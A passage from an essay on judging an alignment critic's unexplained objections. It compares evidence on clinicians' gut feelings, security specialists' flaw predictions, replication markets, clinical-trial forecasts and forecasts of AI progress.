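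Extra testing could explain a good part of the Norwegian result, but probably not all of it. As a rough calculation, suppose that the feeling was worthless, so that cancer was equally common in both groups, and that doctors found every cancer in the patients they investigated and none in the others. Cancer diagnoses would then be 89.5 / 30.6 = 2.9 times as common among the patients who had worried their doctor, whereas the study found an odds ratio of 6.35. The Spanish doctors also tested more after an alarm, sending 52 per cent of these patients to specialists, compared with 32 per cent of the patients they felt reassured about.

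Acting on an alarm can also make it look less accurate than it was. The English clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 82 per cent of the children who gave them a gut feeling and 26 per cent of the others. If the drugs kept some of those children out of hospital, the clinicians were right to worry about them, but their alarms were counted as false. Turnbull and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because other studies found that antibiotics did not reduce admissions for such infections.

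Sometimes the direction of a study's error is unclear. *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes* (Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,634 calls to a São Paulo hospital's rapid response team, which comes at short notice to patients who may be deteriorating. Nurses made 27 per cent of the calls out of worry alone. Of those patients, 40 per cent went on to intensive care, compared with 50 per cent when only abnormal vital signs had prompted the call. Worried nurses may have called early enough for the team to prevent a crisis, as the title implies, or they may have called about patients who were less ill. The records cannot settle this because they include only patients for whom somebody called.

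An alignment critic's alarm can distort her record in all these ways. A team that respects her may search the plan she objects to unusually hard and find a flaw it would have missed in another plan, which makes her look more accurate than she is. If the team quietly strengthens the plan and it works, she looks less accurate than she is. If the team drops the plan, as teams often will, no one learns whether she was right.

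The best way round this problem is to choose at random whose alarms other people hear about, and to measure an outcome that an alarm can't cause by itself. A trial of an American system named CONCERN came close to this. The system calculates an hourly risk score from how often and when nurses assess a patient, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. The researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use the system or continue as usual. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55 per cent of patients died in hospital in the units with the system and 0.95 per cent in the others, or one death fewer for every 250 admissions.

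This is the strongest evidence that passing on nurses' concern helps patients. The system infers worry from nurses' behaviour, so the result does not show how accurate a stated hunch is. Wan and colleagues point out that staff training and the display's design may also have contributed to the benefit.

### Whether experience makes the feeling more accurate

The medical evidence is mixed on whether experience makes these feelings more reliable, although people usually cite a critic's long experience as the reason to listen to an unexplained objection. At the Mayo Clinic, reviewers confirmed 68 per cent of the alarms from nurses in their first year and 79 per cent of those from more experienced nurses. In Riga, the likelihood ratio was 4.9 for qualified paediatricians and 2.4 for trainees, but the study included so few children that the difference could be chance. In a Dutch study that Friedemann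 Smith and colleagues reviewed, 43 per cent of the patients referred on a gut feeling by doctors with more than 15 years' experience had cancer, compared with 26 per cent for less experienced doctors.

The Belgian doctors' feelings, by contrast, were no more accurate with experience. Senior doctors less often had such a feeling on top of their clinical impression, perhaps because they had learned to include the same cues in that impression. In England, more experienced clinicians reported gut feelings more often, but Turnbull and colleagues warn that this does not make the feelings more accurate.

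The Dutch and Mayo figures are also weaker evidence of skill than they look, because they give the share of alarms that were correct, which depends on the patients as well as the doctor or nurse. Doctors with long careers may have older patients, who get cancer more often, and a new nurse may call for help sooner. Neither comparison includes the cases each group missed. The Mayo result suggests that the first year of practice matters, but none of these studies gives good reason to think that a doctor's hunches keep improving for fifteen years.

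Even a newly qualified nurse meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition better than an alignment critic does. The nurse sees hundreds of patients a year and often learns within a day or two whether a worry was justified. In the English study, half of the children who went into hospital did so within two days. A critic who judges methods for systems far more capable than today's doesn't have that many cases to learn from and can't find out so quickly whether a worry was justified.

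An alignment critic also lacks a clear idea of what success looks like. Van den Bruel and colleagues cite research suggesting that a doctor's gut feeling depends above all on knowing what is normal, and much less on knowing the serious disease. This would help explain how family doctors can have useful hunches about illnesses they rarely see. Van den Bruel told the University of Oxford that vaccination has made serious infections so uncommon that doctors now have less experience of them. But those doctors have seen thousands of children recover. The critic may have read hundreds of plans, but almost none that are known to be sound for systems more capable than their overseers.

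### Worry as a reason to call for an examination

Many hospitals let a nurse call the rapid response team out of worry alone, even if every vital sign is normal. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) cites one hospital where worry or concern accounted for nearly a quarter of the calls. However, Douw and colleagues found that some hospitals also require abnormal vital signs and others do not recognise worry at all. In 2015 they considered it unclear whether accepting worry as a reason to call led to better outcomes for patients.

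Where hospitals accept a nurse's worry as a reason to call the team, the team examines the patient at the bedside and decides on treatment from what it finds. Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend much the same for family doctors. They think a doctor with a gut feeling that something is wrong should have to examine the child fully, seek advice from a more experienced colleague and tell the parents which changes to watch for. They do not recommend sending every such child to hospital, because inexperienced doctors would then fill emergency departments with healthy children. The English clinicians who gave antibiotics to four fifths of the children who worried them went much further.

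A case in *A Reflective Verbalization Strategy to Trigger Alternative Diagnostic Hypotheses* shows the danger of ignoring the feeling. A 30-year-old man came to a clinic with fever, vomiting and severe diarrhoea. The doctor diagnosed a gut infection but felt that something was wrong. Unable to work out what, the doctor treated the symptoms and sent the man home. He later lost consciousness and returned to the emergency room, where he turned out to have toxic shock syndrome, a life-threatening reaction to bacterial toxins. The feeling was a good reason to keep looking for the right diagnosis, even though it did not reveal what that was.

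An alignment team could adopt a similar rule, under which an experienced critic's unexplained objection is enough to have a plan searched for flaws but not to cancel it. The rule would help only if critics used it. Byrne and colleagues describe a study in which many nurses did not call the response team even though they were worried and knew that the patient met the criteria. Some family doctors told researchers that they left gut feelings out of their referral letters, and others had seen specialists reject referrals based on gut feelings for lack of evidence. A critic who expects the same reception will either keep quiet, which the team will misread, or invent a respectable reason, which the team will waste time refuting.

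How widely a team can extend this right depends on how long a search takes. British hospitals have introduced Martha's Rule, named after a 13-year-old girl who died of sepsis after staff failed to act on her family's concerns. Sebat and colleagues describe it as letting anyone who is alarmed about a patient, including a relative, call for an urgent review. Relatives raise many false alarms. *Parental Ability to Identify Severe Illnesses in Their Children* found that 82.5 per cent of parents whose child was not severely ill were worried, so a parent's worry would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 even if every parent of a severely ill child was worried. When the question was instead whether the child seemed particularly ill or something was seriously wrong, the false-alarm rate fell to 27 per cent. A hospital can respond to such weak evidence because looking at a patient takes minutes. An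 alignment team that needs a month to search a plan would have to reserve the full search for critics with better records, or start with an afternoon's discussion and continue only if it found something.

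## How well security specialists predict flaws

Security specialists' work resembles the alignment critic's more than doctors' work does. They judge systems that people have designed, and a system can seem sound for years before somebody breaks it. A specialist who distrusts a system may be predicting that it has a flaw somewhere, that a particular part of it is flawed, or that attackers will exploit a known flaw. Researchers have compared all three kinds of prediction with what happened, and a good record at one kind is little evidence of a good record at the others.

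### Predicting that a system has some flaw

Anyone can build an impressive record by predicting that cheap software is insecure. Researchers at the security company Tripwire posed as a customer with no technical knowledge and hired freelance developers to build websites, accepting bids of up to $250. According to Help Net Security's *Websites built by freelance developers are plagued with security failures* (2017), all ten finished sites they received had critical security failures, so a critic who predicted this for every site without looking at any of them would have been right each time.

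Professional software can be nearly as bad. *A Survey on Developer Centred Security* cites a 2013 finding that 88 per cent of 11,748 apps on Google Play had at least one cryptographic problem. When problems are that common, even a good critic's opinion changes the estimate little. With the hit rate and false-alarm rate from the earlier worked example, her objection would raise the chance of a problem from 88 to 96 per cent, and her silence would lower it only to 73 per cent. The developers should look for problems in either case.

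Many published defences for machine-learning models also looked strong in their inventors' own tests, but researchers later broke them with tests designed for the specific defence. An alignment team whose plan depends on a new defence of this kind should expect problems even before consulting the critic.

A system can have a flaw without failing, though. An app with a cryptographic problem may still protect most of its users, and a training method may have a weakness that never affects how the model behaves. The critic in the opening case makes the stronger claim that the plan will fail, and a record of correctly predicting flaws would be poor evidence that she can reliably predict failure.

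### The post-quantum competition

Cryptography is a harder test of general suspicion because a large share of its new designs survive. Large quantum computers could break much of the encryption now in use, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers to submit replacements. In 2017 it posted 69 complete submissions. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, counted how many of them other cryptographers had since broken.

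Bernstein, a cryptographer and persistent critic of NIST's process, counted a scheme as broken only if published work showed that defeating its smallest proposed version would take less effort than searching for a key of AES-128, a standard cipher. He counted unclear cases as unbroken. By November 2023, cryptographers had broken 33 of the 69 schemes (48 per cent), 21 of them during the first round of public review and 12 afterwards.

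Bernstein warns that the true failure rate could be much higher, since nobody can count undiscovered attacks. Researchers are still looking for attacks, and the security company Keyfactor (2026) describes a wave of claimed and confirmed results in the summer of 2026. One of them reduced the estimated safety margin of SQIsign, a newer scheme that NIST is considering.

A designer who was 90 per cent sure of a submission was therefore probably too confident, and a sceptic who gave it about an even chance without reading it was nearly right. One test of whether specialists could tell which schemes would fail is NIST's selection of submissions for a second round in January 2019. It kept 28 of the 48 that nobody had yet broken.

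| | Broken later | Not known to be broken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST kept it | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| NIST dropped it | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 12 | 36 | 48 |

If NIST's decision to drop a scheme counts as an objection, its hit rate was 2 in 12 (17 per cent) and its false-alarm rate was 18 in 36 (50 per cent). The likelihood ratio is one third, so on these figures an objection from NIST was evidence that a scheme would survive.

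This doesn't show that NIST's specialists judged security worse than chance, because they also dropped schemes for other reasons, such as inefficiency, and wanted to keep a variety of designs. Bernstein suspects that they favoured fast schemes and that fast schemes tend to be less secure. He also thinks that cryptographers may have spent more time attacking the schemes that NIST kept, in which case some of the dropped ones could have flaws that nobody has looked for.

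The failures were also not independent, since the 12 later breaks came from only seven separate discoveries, one of which broke four related schemes. Bernstein calculates that a random choice would have done as badly as NIST less than one time in 100, but he acknowledges that the calculation treats every break as a separate event.

Bernstein's paper also contains a rough record of early doubts. To check his data, he went through another commentator's list of first-round results, which noted some problem short of a break for 10 of the 48 surviving schemes. Four of those 10 were later broken, compared with 8 of the other 38. This gives a likelihood ratio of 2, but a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five. Bernstein also thinks the commentator had misread a source in three of the four cases. The notes were specific complaints, so even a larger number of them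 would reveal little about hunches.

Bernstein describes a better test, which he leaves for future work. People who have seen several designs of one type fail may distrust the next, as he distrusts encryption schemes that advertise a mathematical property called non-commutativity as a security improvement. Researchers could turn such a suspicion into a fixed rule, use it to choose among past schemes, and count how many of the chosen schemes failed over the following years. He points out that a bad rule would discourage people from using secure systems. The critic in the opening case extrapolates from past plans in much the same way but has not stated the rule.

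General suspicion can be useful without such a test if acting on it has little downside. On the cr.yp.to blog (2026), Bernstein recalls years of warnings that post-quantum designs and software would fail. He recommended adding the new encryption on top of the existing kind rather than rejecting it, so that the old layer would remain if the new one proved faulty. Users could follow this advice without knowing which program had the bug.

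A specialist can also be right that designs will fail but wrong about why. None of the attacks that broke the 33 schemes in the post-quantum competition was a quantum attack, so a specialist who expected failures because quantum computers make attacks harder to analyse would have been wrong about the cause.

### Finding the flaw

Code review, in which a programmer reads another's code before it goes into use, is a good setting for measuring hit rates because researchers can choose code whose flaws they already know. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection* describes an experiment in which 30 hired reviewers inspected a small web application with seven known flaws. None found all seven. Reviewers differed greatly in how many they found, but neither experience nor education predicted who would do well.

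Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. Some who seemed better at spotting flaws may therefore just have been quicker to call something a flaw.

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger experiment with 150 participants, most of them software engineers. Each reviewed 160 lines of code in which the researchers had planted two flaws. The code wrote users' private data to an error log, and it protected passwords with an outdated algorithm. Of the 33 reviewers who received no special instructions, 1 found the first flaw and 7 found the second. Of the 41 told to focus on security, 19 found the first and 25 found the second.

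With instruction, the share of flaws that reviewers found rose from 12 to 54 per cent, about four and a half times as many. Braz and colleagues describe the instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Adding a security checklist brought no further improvement, even when the researchers tailored it to the code and its flaws.

Several of the uninstructed reviewers said they had been thinking about something else, such as whether the code was well organised. An expert's silence is therefore hard to interpret unless the team knows what she was looking for. If a reviewer catches only 3 per cent of a certain kind of flaw, her approval is almost no evidence that the code is free of it. If the critic in the opening case had read the plan mainly to check its mathematics, her approval would be little evidence that truthfulness will carry over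 to hard questions.

Years of professional experience did not predict success in this experiment either, but more specific experience seems to matter. The only uninstructed reviewer who noticed the leak into the error log worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about this kind of mistake. Two security engineers who helped prepare the experiment each found both flaws, but two people are far too few to show how specialists do in general.

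Votipka studied how experts and non-experts search for software flaws and found that they follow the same process but draw on different kinds of security experience. This fits the psychological research on fractionated expertise. It also means a team would do better to ask what kinds of failure the critic has seen for herself than how long she has worked in the field.

Records from real projects suggest that time and care matter as well. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, examined reviews from Chromium OS, an open-source operating system. They compared 516 reviews that caught a security flaw with 374 that missed one, according to *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024). Longer reviews were more likely to catch the flaw, and changes spread over many directories were more likely to hide it. (The counts do not give a hit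 rate of 58 per cent, because the researchers picked reviews according to how they had turned out.)

Adding more reviewers may help less than a team expects. *SeRe* (2026) summarises a study of 3,126 open-source projects in which those with more thorough reviews had fewer vulnerabilities, while the number of reviewers made little difference. An earlier study of the Chromium browser found some signs that reviews by more than two people did better, so the question isn't settled. But if reviewers tend to miss the same flaws, as alignment critics who learned from the same essays may, one thorough reading could well be more useful than several quick ones.

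The most encouraging evidence for a team that has received an unexplained objection comes from an earlier experiment that Braz and colleagues describe. Many developers missed a common, easily detected flaw when they reviewed some code. After the researchers told them that the code contained a vulnerability, a significant share of those who had missed it found it on the second attempt. This suggests that being told a flaw exists can help reviewers find it.

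That experiment may overstate how much a critic's warning helps, for two reasons. All the developers who looked again had received the warning, and some of them might have found the flaw on a second reading without it. The warning was also always true. A critic's warning will sometimes be false, and a team convinced by a false warning may "find" a flaw in a sound plan.

### What AI has found in systems that people had already reviewed

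AI systems can now find weaknesses that human reviewers missed. Cryptographers have studied AES, the cipher Bernstein used as his benchmark, for more than 25 years. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model found that a shortened version, with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10, has a smaller safety margin than cryptographers had measured. The full cipher still has plenty of margin.

Specialists had thus missed a real weakness in one of the most heavily examined designs in the world, but those who trusted the cipher were still right. Its designers had included more rounds than they needed to resist the known attacks, and this protected users from a weakness that nobody had yet found. An alignment team can likewise respond to an unexplained objection by widening its safety margin where possible, even if it can't identify what the critic has noticed.

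AI reviewers share some of human reviewers' limitations. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that language models find more flaws when their instructions are simple and name a specific kind of vulnerability, much as the human reviewers did better when told to focus on security. A model may miss a flaw in one run and find it in another, so a run that finds no flaws doesn't show that the code is secure. Models can also report more suspected flaws than people have time to check.

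An AI search would probably cost less than a month of a research team's time, so a much weaker objection could justify one. Checking the results would be harder than it is for software. A programmer can often confirm a reported flaw by running the code, but if an AI claims that a training method will fail in a far more capable system, the team may have no way to test that second opinion.

### Predicting whether a flaw will matter

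According to Tenable's *EPSS Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Exploits*, attackers have exploited about 6 per cent of published software vulnerabilities. A forecaster who predicted that no flaw would be exploited would therefore be right about 94 per cent of the time, but would fail to identify any of the flaws that attackers do exploit.

Many organisations rank flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines specialists' ratings of things like the ease of an attack and the damage it would do into a severity score. This score reflects what an attacker could do. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead uses data on past attacks to estimate the probability that somebody will exploit the flaw. Its first version was a formula simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) describes a later version built with machine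 learning and finds that it is significantly better than static baselines at choosing which flaws to repair first.

Formulas also beat experts in many of the studies that followed Meehl's, and security has unusually good data for building them. Tenable counted 13,807 published flaws that attackers had exploited. Alignment researchers have no comparable record of how often the failures they describe occur.

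Since October 2008, Microsoft has published its specialists' predictions in an Exploitability Index, which rates newly repaired flaws by how likely working attack code is to appear within 30 days. DV Hardware reported that 8 of the 20 predictions in the first month were correct. Reavey (2008), who ran Microsoft's security response centre, nevertheless thought in *One Month Analysis* that the index was doing pretty well.

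The details partly support him. Attack code appeared for four of the rated flaws, and all four were among the nine that Microsoft had put in its highest category. If the ratings had been meaningless, this would have happened less than 3 per cent of the time. Every error was a warning about code that didn't appear. The specialists could rank the flaws, but they predicted attack code too often for most of their predictions to come true. One month is a small sample. In the first half of 2009, Microsoft got 57 of 87 predictions right, or 66 per cent, according to ITBusiness.ca.

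False alarms do Microsoft little harm if they persuade customers to install fixes sooner. Outside security firms also help the company validate its predictions each month. Even so, Microsoft concedes in its description of the index that attackers may never use a flaw they could exploit reliably. Whether they use it depends partly on what they find attractive, which a specialist can't learn by studying the code.

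Specialists have done worse when asked for probabilities. Holm, Sommestad and colleagues, in *Expert Assessment on the Probability of Successful Remote Code Execution Attacks*, surveyed 15 participants in an international cyber defence exercise before it began. They estimated how likely an attack was to succeed under eight sets of conditions, which differed in, for example, whether the attacker already had a user's access to the service. The average estimates ranged from 43 to 86 per cent. In a second paper, *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks*, the same researchers compared the estimates with real attacks during the exercise and judged the estimates "fairly inaccurate". Giving more weight to participants with more expertise probably improved the overall prediction.

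The participants' confidence gave little warning that their estimates might be wrong. In one scenario the estimates were close together, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 8 percentage points. In another the standard deviation was 30 points, so many of the estimates must have been badly wrong. Yet average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.5 in the first scenario and 3.3 in the second.

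Estimates like these sometimes have to substitute for measurements. *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks* (Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt, 2012) combined experts' judgments because there were no figures on how difficult such attacks are. *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts* (Holm and Sommestad, 2017) reported 1,223 attack attempts that used ready-made tools against weaknesses identified by automated scanning, of which only 8 succeeded. This shows how often an apparent weakness fails to give a novice a way in, but it doesn't refute the experts' estimates, because skilled attackers would adapt their tools and do much better.

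### Which prediction the critic is making

The critic in the opening case makes two of these predictions: that the plan has a flaw and that the flaw will matter. The security record supports trusting her general suspicion, but the base rate of flaws justifies much of that trust, and the team could have reached a similar estimate without her. The team should therefore ask whether she is more worried about this plan than about most plans she reads.

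If the critic can point to a step, the team should check it, since that takes far less work than searching the whole plan. The team should also keep looking elsewhere, because reviewers in the experiments routinely missed flaws and sometimes reported ones that didn't exist.

The critic's opinion of how much a flaw will matter deserves the least trust, especially when she gives it as a probability. Microsoft's first month suggests that specialists may be better at ranking than at estimating probabilities. The team could ask her which of two plans she expects to fail first, or which of the team's safeguards she would least like to rely on, and give her ranking more weight than any number she adds.

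None of these studies tested unexplained hunches. The code-review experiments gave reviewers credit only for flaws they could identify, so someone who sensed that the code was wrong but couldn't say where counted as having missed the flaw. The experts in the defence exercise gave numbers without reasons, which is closer to reporting a hunch, but they were judging conditions that the researchers had spelled out. A direct test would give specialists both flawed and sound systems and record their suspicions before they had found anything. Without such results, the security record can't provide a hit rate or a false-alarm rate for hunches.

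## Forecasting records in politics, science and AI

Forecasting records can supply some of what the security studies lack. Researchers ask people for a probability, wait for the outcome and score the answer, whether or not they explained it. The records include many predictions that something would fail from people who didn't have to say how.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. She discriminates well if she gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. A person can have one of these skills without the other.

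Suppose that 30 of 100 proposals fail. Anna gives every proposal a 30 per cent chance of failure. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help the team decide which proposals to worry about. Carl gives a 90 per cent chance of failure to each proposal that fails and a 60 per cent chance to each one that works. His forecasts are far too high on average, but they perfectly separate the proposals that fail from those that work.

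Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Anna scores 0.21, which is better than Carl's score of about 0.26. But a team that knew Carl's record would still much rather consult him, because it could read his "90" as "fails" and his "60" as "works". Outsiders can use a forecaster's record to correct poor calibration, but not to correct poor discrimination.

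A critic who only objects or stays silent gives no probability, so the team can't check her calibration. Her likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often she objects to proposals that fail than to those that succeed, measures how well she tells the two apart. The team combines it with the base rate of failure to estimate the probability that a proposal she objects to will fail.

### Political experts and forecasting tournaments

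The best-known study of expert forecasts is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades, he collected some 82,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. For each question, they typically divided 100 per cent among three outcomes, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same.

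On average, the experts did little better than someone who gave each of three possible outcomes a one-in-three chance, and they did worse than simple rules such as predicting that the present trend would continue. They were more accurate than undergraduates, so knowledge helped up to a point, but specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than well-read outsiders.

The experts' style of thinking mattered more to their accuracy than their knowledge did. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many small ones and change their minds more readily. Foxes were better at both calibration and discrimination. Hedgehogs did worst when they made long-range forecasts in their own speciality, where they had the most material for a confident story.

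A critic who rejects alignment proposals because of one deep theory, as Yudkowsky does, resembles the forecasters Tetlock called hedgehogs. That is a reason to treat her probability estimates as less extreme than she states them, but not to ignore her, because hedgehogs' bold forecasts were occasionally right when almost everyone else was wrong.

Tetlock's later results were more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015 a research agency of the US intelligence services ran tournaments in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events, and Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team. About an hour of training in probability made forecasters roughly 10 per cent more accurate, and working in teams also helped. The top 2 per cent, whom Tetlock named superforecasters, mostly kept their lead the following year, whereas people who had merely been lucky would have fallen back towards the average.

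The volunteers had advantages that Tetlock's first experts mostly lacked. Their questions were precise and generally closed within a year, and they saw their scores. These circumstances come close to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition.

### Predicting which published findings will fail

Scientists replicate a study by running it again on new participants to see whether they find the same effect. A forecast that a published finding won't replicate is a good proxy for an unexplained objection, because the forecaster doesn't have to say what was wrong with the original study.

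*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled data from four projects covering 103 findings from psychology, economics and other social sciences. Before anyone knew the results, researchers gave forecasts in a survey and then traded contracts on the findings. Each contract paid one token if its finding replicated and nothing if it didn't, so the closing price can be read as the traders' joint estimate of the probability of replication. The surveys classified 66 per cent of the findings correctly and the markets 73 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

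The traders were too trusting overall. Their prices implied that 63 per cent of the findings would replicate, and 49 per cent did. But when they expected a failure they were nearly always right: 28 of the 31 findings priced below 50 per cent failed. That works out at a hit rate of 54 per cent, a false-alarm rate of 6 per cent and a likelihood ratio of about 9. Their optimism was worth much less, since about a third of the findings they expected to replicate did not. (Some of the replications were too small to detect a weak but real effect reliably. A few "failures" may therefore be false, which would flatter the pessimists.)

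This is the best evidence in any field that unexplained doubts can be informative. But the traders could see an obvious clue, the original p-value of each finding. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect, so a smaller one is more convincing. Findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated 74 per cent of the time, and the rest replicated 28 per cent of the time. Those shares imply that a rule based only on the p-value would have classified about 73 per cent of the findings correctly, the same as the market.

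The market prices probably reflected some information beyond what the rule used. They correlated with the outcomes at 0.58, compared with 0.46 for the p-value category, and the market's warnings were fewer and more reliable than the rule's. Still, much of what looks like scientific intuition here could be people reading the p-value.

The newest studies broadly agree with the older ones. In a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, two teams forecast whether 3,000 papers would replicate. One used surveys and markets, and the other had small groups discuss each claim before judging it. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* checks the forecasts against 37 replications, a small sample for judging 3,000 forecasts, and reports that the markets classified 73 per cent correctly and the discussion groups 68 per cent. Three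 automated methods in the same programme were not consistently effective, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

The programme also gives a firmer base rate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports successful replications of 151 out of 274 claims, or 55 per cent, and 49 per cent when counted by paper. No alignment team has a starting point nearly as good as this base rate.

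Forecasting results are weaker for famous studies. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found that 16 of 28 classic experiments (57 per cent) replicated, while market prices implied that 70 per cent would. The correlation between prices and outcomes was 0.43 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.69). For the survey forecasts it was 0.26, which could have been due to chance.

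Forecasters' skill at predicting study results may depend largely on seeing an original p-value. In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes in the Defense Advanced Research*, 39 participants forecast tests of 22 new hypotheses, which had no original results, and showed little sign of being able to predict the outcomes. The study was too small to rule out some ability.

Experience did not obviously help either. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science* compares beginners with experienced assessors on claims from COVID-19 preprints. After discussion, the beginners classified 69 per cent of the claims correctly and the experienced group 61 per cent. The difference was not significant, but the result does not support giving extra weight to an experienced critic's doubts.

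### Predicting the results of clinical trials

Jonathan Kimmelman's research group has collected forecasts from people with much more at stake. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) asked scientists about to run a trial how likely the treatment was to show a statistically significant benefit on the trial's main measure. Of the 740 who answered, 104 had results by the time of the analysis.

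The trial leaders gave their trials an average 60 per cent chance of success, and 43 per cent succeeded. Their Brier score was 0.25, no better than saying 50 per cent every time. They were much worse at predicting practical matters. On average they gave themselves a 72 per cent chance of finishing on time, and 13 per cent did. Only one in six of the leaders Benjamin and colleagues approached replied, so the rest may have been better or worse at forecasting.

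Only 12 of the 104 trials concerned cancer. Kimmelman's group has also asked cancer specialists to forecast the results of randomised trials in their own field, and individually they too did no better than if they had always answered 50 per cent.

The trial leaders could still tell, to some extent, which trials would succeed. When one successful and one unsuccessful trial are picked at random, there is a 76 per cent chance that the leader of the successful trial had given the higher probability of success. Of the 43 trials whose leaders gave them an even chance of success or less, 32 failed, compared with 27 of the other 61.

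| Source of the doubt | Share that failed | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication markets, price below 50% | 50% | 54% | 6% | 9 | 90% |
| Replication surveys, average below 50% | 50% | 38% | 4% | 10 | 91% |
| Rule using only the original p-value | 50% | about 75% | about 30% | 2.5 | about 72% |
| Trial leaders, 50% or less for their own trial | 57% | 54% | 24% | 2.2 | 74% |

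Replication is more predictable than trial results, but the gap is smaller than it looks. The two DARPA-funded teams distinguished successes from failures as well as the trial leaders did, at 76 per cent. The trial leaders' main problem was calibration. They were judging their own work and hoped it would succeed, whereas replication forecasters usually have no stake in the finding. A market price also pools many people's opinions, which cancels some of their errors, while each trial had one forecaster.

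The rest of the gap reflects a real difference in the available evidence. Replication forecasters know how an almost identical experiment turned out, but trial forecasters often have no comparable result because nobody has yet tried the treatment on enough patients.

The plan in the opening case is more like a new trial, or one of the 22 new hypotheses, than a replication, because there is no earlier result with a p-value. A critic might instead doubt a published safety result, for example by predicting that a training method which made one model more honest won't do the same for another. That doubt is closer to the replication forecasts, so their good record gives more reason to trust it.

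### Telling inventors that their inventions will fail

The Inventor's Assistance Program, a Canadian service, told inventors for a modest fee whether their ideas were likely to fail. Its analysts rated each invention on 37 criteria, including whether it would work, what it would cost to make and whether anyone would want it, and then gave it an overall grade. The economist Thomas Åstebro later tracked the inventions' outcomes. Of 411 with the lowest grades, five reached the market, and none of those succeeded commercially.

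About 7 per cent of the inventions Åstebro traced reached the market, so the service would have been right about 93 per cent of the time if it had predicted failure for every invention. A low grade raised the chance of failure to nearly 99 per cent, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 6.

Some of these predictions came true because inventors believed them. About half of the inventors who received a low grade stopped work. But even among those who continued, only about 5 in 200 (2.5 per cent) reached the market, still well below 7 per cent.

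The analysts scored each invention against the same list of criteria and could tell the inventor where it had done badly. Their success shows that outsiders can recognise early that a project will fail, often better than its inventor can, but it supports systematic judgment more than unexplained alarm.

### Forecasts of AI progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how the tournament rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for reasons that improved others' forecasts. The institute has since scored the 38 of its 172 questions that have known outcomes.

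Almost all the participants underestimated how quickly AI would improve. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that, across four AI questions, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, and experts 24.6 per cent. The participants were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

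Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. As individuals, neither group beat two crude rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but even the median didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

The institute found essentially no link between short-run accuracy and long-run views, which is the result that matters most for alignment. People who did well on the 38 questions were about as worried about human extinction as people who did badly. Nobody knows yet whose long-run views are right, so this doesn't prove that short-run skill is irrelevant to long-run accuracy. But a team can't settle an argument about far more capable systems by checking who has the better scores so far. The advance predictions Ngo demanded would have been useful evidence about Yudkowsky's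 judgment, but they probably wouldn't have settled how far to trust it.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found the same bias. Superforecasters and the public made the largest errors, and AI experts made smaller ones. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as things they expected in six months took six to eighteen months. Despite their commercial motive for optimism, their forecasts were more accurate than those of superforecasters, who have the best record in geopolitics.

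The worst misses were in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from over 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would first solve an unsolved problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving one by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94 per cent by September.

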